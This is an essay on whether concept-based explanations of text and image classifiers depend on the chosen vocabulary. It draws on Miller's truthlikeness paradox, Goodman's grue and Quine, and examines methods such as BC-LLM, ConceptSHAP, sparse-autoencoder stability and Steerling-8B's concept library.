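Changing the concept list can change the weights, the order of importance and the conclusions readers draw, even if the classifier stays the same. The claim that explanations are relative to a vocabulary can mean several things. The mildest reading is that the vocabulary determines which questions an explanation can answer. A stronger one is that importance rankings depend on the vocabulary even though predictions do not. The strongest is that there is no vocabulary-independent fact about why a model produced its output, which would leave a concept explanation with nothing to be right or wrong about.

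### The question behind a weight

Suppose a classifier gives four stars to the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Someone who asks why it didn't give five stars wants to hear about the waiter, while someone who asks why it didn't give two wants to hear about the lobster and the decor. Both answers can be true at the same time.

Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this observation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In it, a why-question has a topic (here, the four stars), a contrast class (the other ratings the questioner has in mind) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson about a fatal road accident. A doctor would give the cause of death as haemorrhage, a lawyer as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a town planner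 as tall shrubs at the bend, and all four may be right.

A concept list determines much of an explanation in advance. It supplies the contrast, because each weight compares texts that match on every other listed concept, and it limits the possible reasons. If the list contains only food, service, ambiance and noise, no weight can show whether the classifier responds to the length of a review. Some reasons aren't properties of texts. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) cites Fabio Paglieri's suggestion to ask who gains and who loses from an AI system. The answer may explain why a company built the system that way.

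The claim about questions is therefore true, but it makes explanations relative only in a mild sense. Once someone has fixed the question, the vocabulary doesn't determine the answer. Not every relevance relation is acceptable, either. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory puts no limit on these relations, so the positions of the stars could count as explaining the date of President Kennedy's death. Concept lists need a limit too, or "bird pizza" would be as legitimate a perspective on bird species as any other. A sensible minimum requirement is that changing the named property changes the output in the way the weight implies.

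### Miller's weather

The claim about rankings has a well-known counterpart in the philosophy of science. Karl Popper thought that scientific theories are probably false, but that later ones can be closer to the truth than earlier ones. Pavel Tichý suggested in 1974 measuring this closeness by counting a theory's errors about a set of basic facts. David Miller replied with an example about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes this example in detail.

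Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One theory predicts cold, rainy and windy weather, which is wrong on one point. Another predicts cold, dry and still weather, which is wrong on all three. Miller then defines two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary is as complete as the old one.

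| Ordinary description | Errors | Description in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The counts swap because a theory that is wrong about the heat gets "Minnesotan" right exactly when it is also wrong about the rain. *Corroboration and uncertainty* (Eyre, 2024) lists all eight possible descriptions. The counts change only for the cold, rainy, windy one and the cold, dry, still one.

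Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may look like an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definitions work equally well in reverse. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and complain that "rainy" is the artificial compound.

The problem affects numerical quantities as well as yes/no facts, as Miller argued in *The accuracy of predictions* (1975). Suppose one forecast is 1 degree too warm and 1 millimetre too wet, while another is 2 degrees too warm and 2 millimetres too dry. The first is closer on both temperature and rain. But someone could instead describe the weather by the temperature in degrees plus the rainfall in millimetres, and by the temperature plus twice the rainfall. The first forecast's errors on these quantities are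 2 and 3, and the second's are 0 and −2, so the second is closer on both. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) applies a variant of Miller's argument to degrees of belief, which some philosophers also judge by their distance from the truth.

### What carries over to concepts

Miller's example applies most directly to concept accuracy, which also counts errors over a list. Suppose one detector is wrong only about whether a review praises the food, and another is wrong about the food, the service and the ambiance. On a list of those three concepts, the first makes one error and the second makes three. Now replace "praises the service" with "praises both the food and the service, or neither", and replace the ambiance concept in the same way. The first now makes three errors and the second makes one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues admitted image models to their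 Rashomon set partly on concept accuracy, so rewriting the concept list in this way could admit different models.

A detector that gets an entire review right in one vocabulary also gets it right in the other, and a correctly translated formula gives the same output in both. Only the number of errors depends on how the vocabulary divides up the review.

Concept weights depend on the list in a similar way. The earlier predictor used only food but appeared to reward service in another vocabulary. Rankings read directly from the weights also depend on the list, as does the number of concepts an explanation needs. But rankings of specified edits don't. If deleting all praise for the food lowers a classifier's output by 2, and deleting all praise for the service lowers it by 1.5, the food edit has the larger effect. Splitting food into meat, fish, vegetarian dishes and desserts may put service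 at the top of a chart of average contributions, but it doesn't change the effect of either deletion.

Miller's vocabularies also differ in another way from the linear translations that preserve a formula. Suppose scores are +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a predictor returns the service score. If "agreement" means that a review praises both food and service or neither, the list {food, agreement} contains the same information as {food, service}. But the service score is now food × agreement, which a weighted sum of the two can't express. If all four combinations of praise are equally common, the best linear formula on the new list gives both concepts a weight of zero and explains none of the variation in the output.

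A predictor that flags reviews with mixed opinions would produce the opposite result. It depends on agreement, so it is easy to express with {food, agreement} but impossible to express with a weighted sum over {food, service}. The two lists are logically equivalent, but one may suit a given predictor better. Allowing products of concepts in the formula would let both lists express the predictor, though one would need a more complicated formula.

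### Translating the uncertainty as well

Eyre thinks Miller's paradox arises because philosophers left out uncertainty. Real observations and forecasts contain errors, and a change of vocabulary should translate those errors too. Eyre scores hot, rainy and windy as +1 and their opposites as −1, so the Minnesotan score is heat × rain and the Arizonan score is heat × wind.

If errors in heat, rain and wind are independent and equally large, errors in the new scores are correlated, because a mistake about heat also affects the other two new scores. A distance that accounts for these correlations gives the cold, rainy, windy theory a penalty of 4 in both vocabularies and the cold, dry, still theory a penalty of 12 in both. The second theory's only error in the new vocabulary is "cold", but its penalty is large because getting heat wrong and the other two new scores right requires three independent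 mistakes about the original quantities.

The same method works for penalties on concept weights. For the predictor that returns 2 × food, switching to the list {service, food + service} raised the ridge penalty from 4 to 8, because the weights became −2 and 2. If the analyst translates the penalty as well as the weights, the penalty becomes the square of the second weight plus the square of the sum of both weights, which is 4 + 0 = 4. Fitting would then produce the same predictor with either list.

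But someone still has to decide which vocabulary the original penalty belongs to. Eyre acknowledges that the weather example has a corresponding problem, since the ranking would reverse if errors in heat, "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" were the independent ones. For weather, measurements can show which errors tend to occur together. There is usually no such evidence for the assumption in a ridge penalty that weights on food and service are probably small but weights on their sum and difference need not be.

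### "Grue" and the texts nobody has tested

Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about evidence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

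As with "Minnesotan", whether "grue" looks artificial depends on which words one starts with. Someone who starts with "grue" and a partner word, "bleen", that reverses the colours can define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman called predicates that support predictions about new cases "projectible". He argued that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because people have successfully used "green" in many past predictions, which makes it better entrenched.

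Concept lists can have the same problem. Define a review as "foodish" if it has up to 300 words and praises the food, or if it is longer and praises the service. If all the reviews tested so far have up to 300 words, "foodish" and "praises the food" have the same score on every one. They also get the same weight and pass the same edit tests, but they make different predictions for a review of 400 words.

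Something like this example can happen in practice. BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and systems often cut off the rest of the text. A concept that describes BERT's behaviour well on short reviews may therefore fail on long ones, where a complaint near the end may have no effect.

An analyst can settle the question about "foodish" by testing a longer review, but some other contrived concept will always fit the tests done so far. Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that this kind of dependence on language affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence. Replacing weights with edit tests therefore doesn't remove the dependence. The analyst still has to assume which results will carry over to untested texts.

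This limits what an analyst can know, but it doesn't support the claim that there is no fact to know. A deterministic classifier's output for the 400-word review is fixed, whichever concept the analyst favours and even if nobody runs the classifier.

### Rabbits, wolves and snow

Demichelis comes closer to the strongest claim by applying an argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to black-box models. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, its head or an animal in that position. Philosophers call this ambiguity the inscrutability of reference.

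On Demichelis's account, a neural network in training is in much the same situation. It receives labeled examples, which is like having someone point and say a word, but it receives no rule for applying the labels. An image classifier trained on photographs that show wolves only in snow may come to use "wolf" for snow. Demichelis also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from use, and that any rule for using a word would need another rule for applying it. It would then be a mistake to ask for the rule behind a network's use of "cat", because neither people nor the network has such a rule.

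Some of this uncertainty is easy to remove. In the wolf example, one can paste the wolf onto grass, or remove it and leave the snow, and see what the classifier returns. Similarly, one could hide the rabbit's ears before asking about "gavagai" again. Quine's argument relied on harder cases, such as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so pointing can't distinguish the two meanings.

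Concepts for text can differ in the same harmless way. "Complains about the waiter" and "contains a complaint about the waiter" always have the same score, so no edit can change one without changing the other. It may be impossible to settle which to use, but the choice doesn't affect any prediction about the classifier. If two concepts would get different scores on some possible text, the classifier's response to that text is evidence about which concept describes the classifier better.

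Wittgenstein's point about rules also leaves room for answers to specific questions. Even if no short rule captures every use of "cat", we can ask whether the classifier would still have returned "cat" without the whiskers. Demichelis accepts that partial interpretations are useful, and considers them morally and legally necessary for systems that may discriminate. The argument is mainly against the hope of a complete and unambiguous explanation. This is a weaker conclusion than that there is no fact about why a system gave an output.

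### The target and the interpreter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that even explanations based on a neural network's internal mechanisms are theory-laden, which means that the best one depends partly on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with. For example, researchers who use a sparse autoencoder to find a network's concepts already assume that concepts correspond to directions in the network's activity and that only a few are active at a time. Different autoencoder designs add further assumptions.

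They also argue that explanations are value-laden, because the right amount of detail depends on what people want to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs much more precision. People also have to choose how to define precision, since an explanation can be accurate by one measure and poor by another.

These arguments support the claims about questions and rankings, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the strongest claim in the same paper. They hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation, in the form of computations over what it has learned to represent. An interpreter's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal activity at each step, not just its output. They classify concept-based methods separately because these don't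 trace the steps from input to output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for the ur-explanation by adapting the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the reality of things like electrons. According to that argument, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a theory that was far from the truth made very successful new predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this to networks, arguing that those which generalise well probably represent real structure in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts a network's activity layer by layer, including after interventions, it probably matches the ur-explanation.

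The argument gives some reason to think there is a mechanism to discover, but much less reason to accept the conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. Two descriptions that are exact translations of each other predict the same activity at every layer, so they pass this test equally well. At most, the test would identify the explanation up to translation. This weaker conclusion fits the finding that autoencoder features change with the random seed while the subspaces they span are reproducible.

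An explanation can also use no human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that one can record every calculation a network makes for a particular input, and that this record proves the input leads to the output. The record is usually far too long to be useful to a reader. But its existence means that explanations depend on a human vocabulary because readers need a short, understandable account, not because facts about the network are missing.

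### Are some concepts more natural?

If logic gives no reason to prefer one vocabulary over another, perhaps facts about the world do. David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and natural properties matter for what things cause. On this view, "green" is better than "grue", and "rainy" is better than "Minnesotan", whatever words people grow up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar view held by David Armstrong, who thought that developed science has to find out which properties are genuine.

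A common objection is that we may not know which properties are natural. Suppose all we learn about the weather is that it is rainy. In ordinary words, this favours "cold, rainy and windy" over "cold, dry and windy", because the theories differ only about rain, but in Miller's words it need not. Defenders can reply that evidence about causes might help identify the natural properties, but we would need that evidence before we could use those properties to rank theories.

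Another reply to Miller, from Tichý, is that descriptions in the two vocabularies don't mean the same thing. Cold, rainy, windy weather is one change away from hot, rainy, windy weather in the ordinary words, but three changes away in the new ones. If these distances are part of what a description means, translating between the vocabularies changes the meaning. A problem with this reply is that physicists normally treat classical mechanics as the same theory whether it takes mass and position or mass and momentum as basic. On Tichý's view, these might be different theories.

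A concept can be natural for describing texts but not for describing a text classifier, which may respond to something else, such as capital letters. If people, or many different networks, independently settle on a concept, that is evidence that it is useful for describing texts, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier uses it.

The most natural concepts for a network might also be ones that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts". They conjecture that people could, with enough time and good explanations, understand everything important about how such networks behave, but they don't argue for this. If it is false, every list of human concepts will leave something out, however well chosen.

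The idea of distances between descriptions does have a practical use. An editor can easily add praise for the service without changing what the text says about the food. This edit changes one score with {food, service} but two with {food + service, food − service}, so the first list is more convenient for people who want to know what happens when they change one thing at a time. This preference depends on what people can easily change in a text and doesn't require a theory of which properties are natural.

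### Changes that don't depend on notation

The best argument against the strongest claim is that someone can specify a change to a text without using any concepts. Anyone who deletes the last three words of the lobster review, reruns the classifier and subtracts the old output from the new one will get the same number, whether they describe the edit as "removing a complaint about service", "making the review less mixed" or "shortening the review". So would someone who spoke only in Miller-style concepts.

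This fits James Woodward's account of causal explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003), where explanations answer questions about what would have happened if something had been different. For a fixed classifier, the facts that answer these questions don't depend on a vocabulary. Two incompatible explanations of the classifier therefore can't both be right, and it is false that no such facts exist.

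However, these facts may not determine a single answer to "why?". Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains at least one complaint, and a review complains about both the waiter and the noise. Deleting either complaint alone leaves the label negative, while deleting both makes it positive. Someone could say the label is negative because of the waiter, the noise, both, or the presence of a complaint. "Because of the waiter" is misleading if it suggests that deleting that complaint would change the label. The last two answers imply the same results for all three deletions, and no further fact about the classifier determines which is "the" reason.

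The best explanation is relative to a vocabulary in a limited sense, because the vocabulary determines how people group and report the effects of changing a text, but not the effects themselves. Many statements of the form "if the text had been different in this way, the output would have changed by this much" are true, so people must select and summarise them. The name of a concept is one such summary. It groups many possible edits, and two editors told to "remove the complaint about service" may make edits that have different effects.

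### Whose vocabulary?

The user's purpose can sometimes settle which grouping to use. A restaurant owner who wants to know what to improve needs food and service to be separate concepts. A developer looking for a bug may need concepts for capital letters or the position of a sentence. But an account of the classifier can suit the user's purpose and still be wrong. The law students who saw a description of a bail model that left out race and gender may have found its concepts more suitable, but the model still used both.

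*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a user. It assumes that the user has a vocabulary, assigns a meaning to each word, and can reason only about formulas of limited complexity. A model is interpretable for that user if its concepts have the meanings the user assigns them, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in a way the user can follow. Different users may need different models, but once the conditions are fixed, whether a model meets them is an objective question.

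Agreement about a concept here means agreement about direction. If a change from x to x′ makes a concept apply more strongly according to the user, it must also raise the model's score:

$$c_{\text{user}}(x') > c_{\text{user}}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; c_{\text{model}}(x') > c_{\text{model}}(x)$$

For example, if a reader thinks one version of a review complains more strongly about noise than another, the model should give that version a higher noise score. The size of the difference doesn't matter, since people have no fixed unit for complaints about noise either.

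Barbiero and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits that became steadily redder. They compared CLIP's similarity scores for "red" and asked two other vision-language models which of two pictures was redder. The three models disagreed in most cases and often got the order wrong. The two models that compared pictures directly also gave different answers when the pictures swapped places. Yet the team recovered the right order perfectly from the internal activity of Moondream2, the worst of the three, by matching each picture to the most similar one in an ordered set of examples. A model may therefore represent a familiar concept well and still use its name unreliably.

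This definition of shared meaning is useful, but it does not determine important features of an explanation. Doubling every score on a concept preserves the order of the scores but halves the concept's weight. The definition also permits leakage. The invented noise detector meets it by always scoring a noisy review higher than a quiet one, even though the detector's exact scores revealed every label.

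The condition that the output depend only on shared concepts is harder to meet. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. A version that predicted the next word from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding an unnamed channel for other information closed most of the gap. But when that channel was unrestricted, changing a concept had only about a third as much effect on the predicted words as in the concept-only version. The model still scored the concepts accurately, so their meanings largely matched the labels, but much of what determined the next word was no longer on the concept list.

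## Which findings survive a change of vocabulary

A finding about a classifier survives a change of vocabulary if someone using a different, equally good concept list would also reach it. Weights rarely survive, because each one depends on the other concepts in the list. Predictions about edited texts are more likely to survive, because people using different lists can make predictions about the same edit. Researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on a single list by searching through many lists, measuring how much information a list contains, taking the concepts from the model itself, or fixing one large list in advance.

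### Searching through many lists

Feng and colleagues built a program called BC-LLM that needs no fixed pool of candidate concepts. A language model extracts short key phrases from every text, such as "chronic kidney disease", and turns the most predictive ones into a starting list of yes/no questions. The program then revises the list, one concept at a time:

1. It drops one concept and splits the texts at random into two halves.
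2. On one half, it fits a regression with the remaining concepts and the key phrases. Key phrases with large weights point to information that the remaining concepts miss.
3. The language model receives those key phrases, proposes about ten replacement questions, and scores the texts on them.
4. The program uses the labels of the other half to decide whether a replacement joins the list.

With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

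$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_{\text{held out}} \mid y_{\text{seen}},\, c_{\text{new}},\, X)}{p(y_{\text{held out}} \mid y_{\text{seen}},\, c_{\text{current}},\, X)}\right\}$$

Here X is the texts, c_current is the current list, and c_new is the same list with one concept replaced by the candidate. The numerator is the probability that a formula over the new list gives to the held-out labels, averaged over all weights that are plausible given the first half. The denominator is the same probability for the current list. If the logarithm of this probability is −240 for the current list and −242 for the new one, the program accepts the candidate with probability e⁻², or about 14%. It always accepts a candidate that fits the held-out labels better.

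Giving the language model only half of the labels is a compromise. If it is given none, it proposes many irrelevant concepts, and the search takes a lot of time and computation. If it is given all of them and the program treats its proposals as correct Bayesian reasoning, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so the program accepts every proposal. Holding back half of the labels lets the program reject proposals that sound sensible but don't predict well.

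The program samples many lists of concepts, and a concept's share is the fraction of those lists that contain it. Two near-synonyms fit almost equally well, so the program switches freely between them and the share is split. As with stability selection, it is safer to count how often the lists contain at least one of the near-synonyms.

### What the theorem promises

Feng and colleagues score a list c by the best expected log-probability that any weights over it can achieve:

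$$L(c) = \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y \mid X, \theta, c)\right]$$

As the number of texts grows, the program provably spends almost all its time on the lists with the highest L, even if the language model's proposals are poor. If several lists tie for the highest L, the theorem as stated guarantees only that the program ends up among them. It doesn't specify how the program divides its time between them.

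The proof also assumes that the best lists differ only in order and that every other list scores lower by at least a fixed amount. A formula with an intercept breaks this assumption, because replacing a question with its negation gives a different list that predicts equally well. The language model must also have some minimum chance of proposing the needed concepts.

The shares can be misleading when two lists predict equally well. Suppose two lists have the same L, but their log-probabilities on a typical text differ by about 0.5, sometimes in favour of one list and sometimes of the other. Over 500 held-out texts, these differences will typically add up to about 11 in one direction by chance. The ratio is then around 60,000 or 1/60,000, so one list seems far better, though a new sample of texts could just as easily favour the other. A high share is therefore good evidence against lists that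 predict worse, but weaker evidence against lists that predict equally well overall but do better on different texts.

### Two studies with clinical notes

Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the correct concepts. They used real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient, with weights of +4 each for unemployment, retirement and alcohol use, −4 for smoking, and +5 for recreational drugs. They didn't tell the language model what the outcome meant. With 400 training notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model that started with the five correct concepts. With 800, the sampled lists were closer to those concepts but still contained many variants of the smoking question.

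Feng and colleagues counted a concept as correct if its scores had a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 with those of a true concept. So "currently smokes", "has a history of smoking" and "does not smoke" could all count as the same finding. This is a reasonable test of whether the program found the right topic, but it doesn't show that the program found the right wording. The wording matters because "currently smokes" and "has a history of smoking" give different predictions for a patient who has quit.

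The other study used real outcomes. A hospital already had a model that used laboratory results and similar data to predict whether heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning it ranked a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted 60% of the time. BC-LLM added four concepts from the doctors' notes, using 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing. The AUC rose to 0.64, compared with 0.59 for a list of concepts that a language model wrote in one attempt. The 95% intervals, 0.58 to 0.70 and 0.52 to 0.65, overlap a great deal, so the study is only weak evidence that the search improved prediction.

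Four clinicians rated the concepts' clinical relevance from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced each concept. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's concepts averaged more than 2.1. The table gives the shares of BC-LLM's concepts.

| Concept in the patient's notes | Share of sampled lists |
|---|---|
| History of drug use | 0.76 |
| Complex medical history | 0.59 |
| Hypertension | 0.47 |
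| Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction | 0.47 |
| Uncontrolled diabetes | 0.41 |
| Frequent hospital admissions | 0.29 |
| Follow-up appointments scheduled | 0.29 |
| Multiple medications | 0.12 |
| Stable at discharge | 0.12 |
| Substance dependence | 0.06 |

Every share is a multiple of 1/17, rounded to two decimals, so the table probably summarises only 17 lists. The gap between 0.47 and 0.41 would then be a single list, and the gap between 0.76 and 0.29 would be eight. Consecutive lists differ by at most one concept, so they are far from independent. Feng and colleagues recommend a longer search than they ran for measuring uncertainty about the concepts.

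The clinicians liked that some concepts pointed to things the hospital could do, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. But the share of 0.29 measures how often the concept helped predict readmission. Hospitals may find it easier to schedule appointments for patients who are already doing well, in which case scheduling more might not prevent any readmissions.

BC-LLM depends much less on the list of concepts someone writes first, but it still depends on the number of concepts, the yes/no format and the language model that proposes and scores them. When Feng and colleagues tried different language models on bird photographs, accuracy averaged 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini and 66.5% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the two models may still have found different concepts.

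The program looks for lists that predict labels, so to explain an existing classifier, an analyst would replace the true labels with the classifier's outputs. Each sampled formula can then predict how the output would change if someone deleted the complaint about the rude waiter. If nearly all of them predict a similar rise, that finding doesn't depend on which sampled list the analyst chose. If the predictions range from no change to a large one, that edit is worth testing on the classifier. Averaging the formulas' weights would make little sense, because each weight belongs to a different list.

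### Does the list contain enough information?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a classifier's accuracy someone could recover from the concept scores alone. They split the classifier f into a lower part, which turns a text into internal activity, and an upper part h, which turns that activity into a prediction. A small network g tries to reconstruct the internal activity from the concept scores v(x). The completeness of a list is

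$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\,\right] - a_r}{P\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\right] - a_r}$$

where y is the true label, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and sup means that g should be the best possible reconstruction. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the reconstruction from concept scores is right 86% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time, completeness is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9.

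Because g can be non-linear, completeness doesn't require the output to be a weighted sum of the concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 if an odd number of concepts are present. If each concept is independently present half the time, the full list has a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one concept reduces it to 0. Studying each concept on its own would suggest that none of them matters.

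If g is flexible enough, two concept lists that are exact translations of each other have the same completeness, even when the translation is not linear. An analyst can use completeness to reject lists that lack necessary information, but not to choose between complete lists.

Completeness also has weaknesses as a measure of how well the concepts explain a particular classifier. The formula compares two accuracies, which can be equal even if the classifier and the reconstruction make their errors on different texts. Replacing the true label y with the classifier's own prediction would fix this. Correlated concepts are a harder problem. If every available review praises both the food and the service or neither, a list containing only "praises the food" can score as complete even if the classifier responds only to service. Leaky scores can also make an incomplete list look complete.

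### Complete lists with different rankings

To divide the credit among concepts, Yeh and colleagues adapt the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. They call the result ConceptSHAP. One can calculate a Shapley value by adding the concepts to an empty list in every possible order, recording how much each concept raises completeness when it enters, and averaging:

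$$s_k = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{k\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

C is the full list of K concepts, and S is the set of concepts added before concept k. The concepts' values add up to the completeness of the full list if an empty list has a completeness of 0.

These values depend on the list of concepts even when the list is complete. Suppose a classifier is always right and labels a review positive exactly when the review praises the food. Suppose also that all four combinations of praise for food and service are equally common. One list contains food and service, and another contains service and "agreement", which is yes if the review praises both or neither. Either list determines the label for every review, so both have a completeness of 1.

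| List | First concept alone | Second concept alone | Both | ConceptSHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, service | 1 | 0 | 1 | Food 1, service 0 |
| Service, agreement | 0 | 0 | 1 | Service 0.5, agreement 0.5 |

With the second list, neither concept helps until the other is present. Whichever is added last gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. Service therefore has a value of 0 with the first list and 0.5 with the second, although the classifier never responds to service. Every edit still has the same effect under both lists.

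Near-synonyms can change the ranking as well, just as splitting food into several dishes did, because duplicates share one concept's value.

Yeh and colleagues also search for complete lists automatically. Many lists can be complete, so the search rewards concepts that closely match a consistent set of examples and differ from one another. These rewards make the concepts easier to interpret, but they also make the final vocabulary depend on how strong the rewards are and how many concepts the researcher asks for.

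### Concepts taken from the model

Another approach is to extract the vocabulary from the network, for example with a sparse autoencoder. The vocabulary then depends on the details of the extraction run, including the random seed used in training, rather than on what a person or language model happens to list.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Each learned 16,384 features and kept 64 active at a time. The paper counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

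On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. When a feature from the smaller group was missing from a run, the region of activity it described was usually still there. Together, the features in this group covered a similar subspace in each run, but each run divided it up differently.

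A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds three features along perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run finds

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

Two training runs can each learn three perpendicular, unit-length feature directions that cover the same three-dimensional space, even though the highest cosine similarity between a feature from one run and a feature from the other is only 0.67. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, no feature from the first run reappears in the second. If a classifier's output is twice the activity along the first run's first direction, the first run's features get weights of 2, 0 and 0, while the second run's get 4/3, −2/3 and 4/3. The three features' total contribution is still the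 same in both runs for every text, so reporting that total is safer than interpreting the −2/3 weight on its own.

Removing unstable features from GPT-2's reconstructed activity affected reconstruction quality and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they are active. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones, and phrases for 4.1% of unstable features and 32.0% of stable ones.

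This suggests keeping only the features that reappear. The researchers pooled features from several runs, selected those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from them. It reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as an ordinary one. But discarding unstable features could hide what an analyst studying a text classifier is looking for. A toxicity classifier that responds to capital letters relies on the kind of surface pattern that many unstable features describe. Unstable features have little effect on GPT-2's general predictions, but they could have a larger effect on such a classifier.

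Stability across seeds also doesn't establish stability across methods, data or numbers of features, which were the same in all 96 runs. Earlier work found that changing the number of features changes the vocabulary too. In text classification, Poché and colleagues got very different concepts for the class "dentist" from two extraction methods. Someone still has to name the features, and some useful ones are probably hard to describe, since the detector that Dugan and colleagues limited to well-described features found fewer AI-written texts than the original network.

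### One library for every model

Another response is to give every model the same list of concepts instead of looking for the best list. The start-up Guide Labs did this for Steerling-8B, a language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The team built a library of 33,732 concepts before training and made the model express its predictions partly in terms of them.

Building the library involved many decisions. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, which gave about 14 million different tags. The team sorted these into 80,000 clusters because coherence improved little beyond 40,000 to 80,000, so a smaller number might also have been defensible. The team discarded about 17,000 clusters that seemed incoherent, and a language model named the rest. Over two or three rounds, the team then merged concepts with similar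 names and descriptions, lowering the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 and then 0.85. Science makes up 38% of the library because the training texts contain a lot of it, and a library built from restaurant reviews would look very different.

Human raters saw words typical of a concept and scored how well different names fitted them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the library's names describe their concepts, at least for the 34 concepts rated. But two libraries with good names can still divide up the same texts differently.

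The paper argues that fixing the concept library constrains the Rashomon set. A fixed library does exclude models that use other concepts, but the remaining models can still use the shared concepts differently, as in the Rashomon slice.

The library doesn't cover everything the model uses, either. Steerling has three unnamed concepts for every named one, about 100,000 in total, plus a residual for whatever is left. The score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of these three parts:

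$$\ell = \ell_{\text{named}} + \ell_{\text{unnamed}} + \ell_{\text{residual}}$$

The team measures "concept contribution" as

$$\frac{|\ell_{\text{named}}| + |\ell_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|\ell_{\text{named}}| + |\ell_{\text{unnamed}}| + |\ell_{\text{residual}}|}$$

Steerling reaches 0.876 after the second stage of training and 0.893 after learning to follow instructions. This measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it is not the share of a prediction that human concepts explain. If the named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual contribute 1, 6 and 1 to a prediction's score, the measure is 0.875, but the named concepts supply only an eighth of the score. If they contribute 5, −5 and 1, the measure is 0.91, but the named and unnamed concepts cancel out and the residual supplies the whole score. Removing the residual raises the measure to 1 by definition, regardless of how much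 the named concepts contribute.

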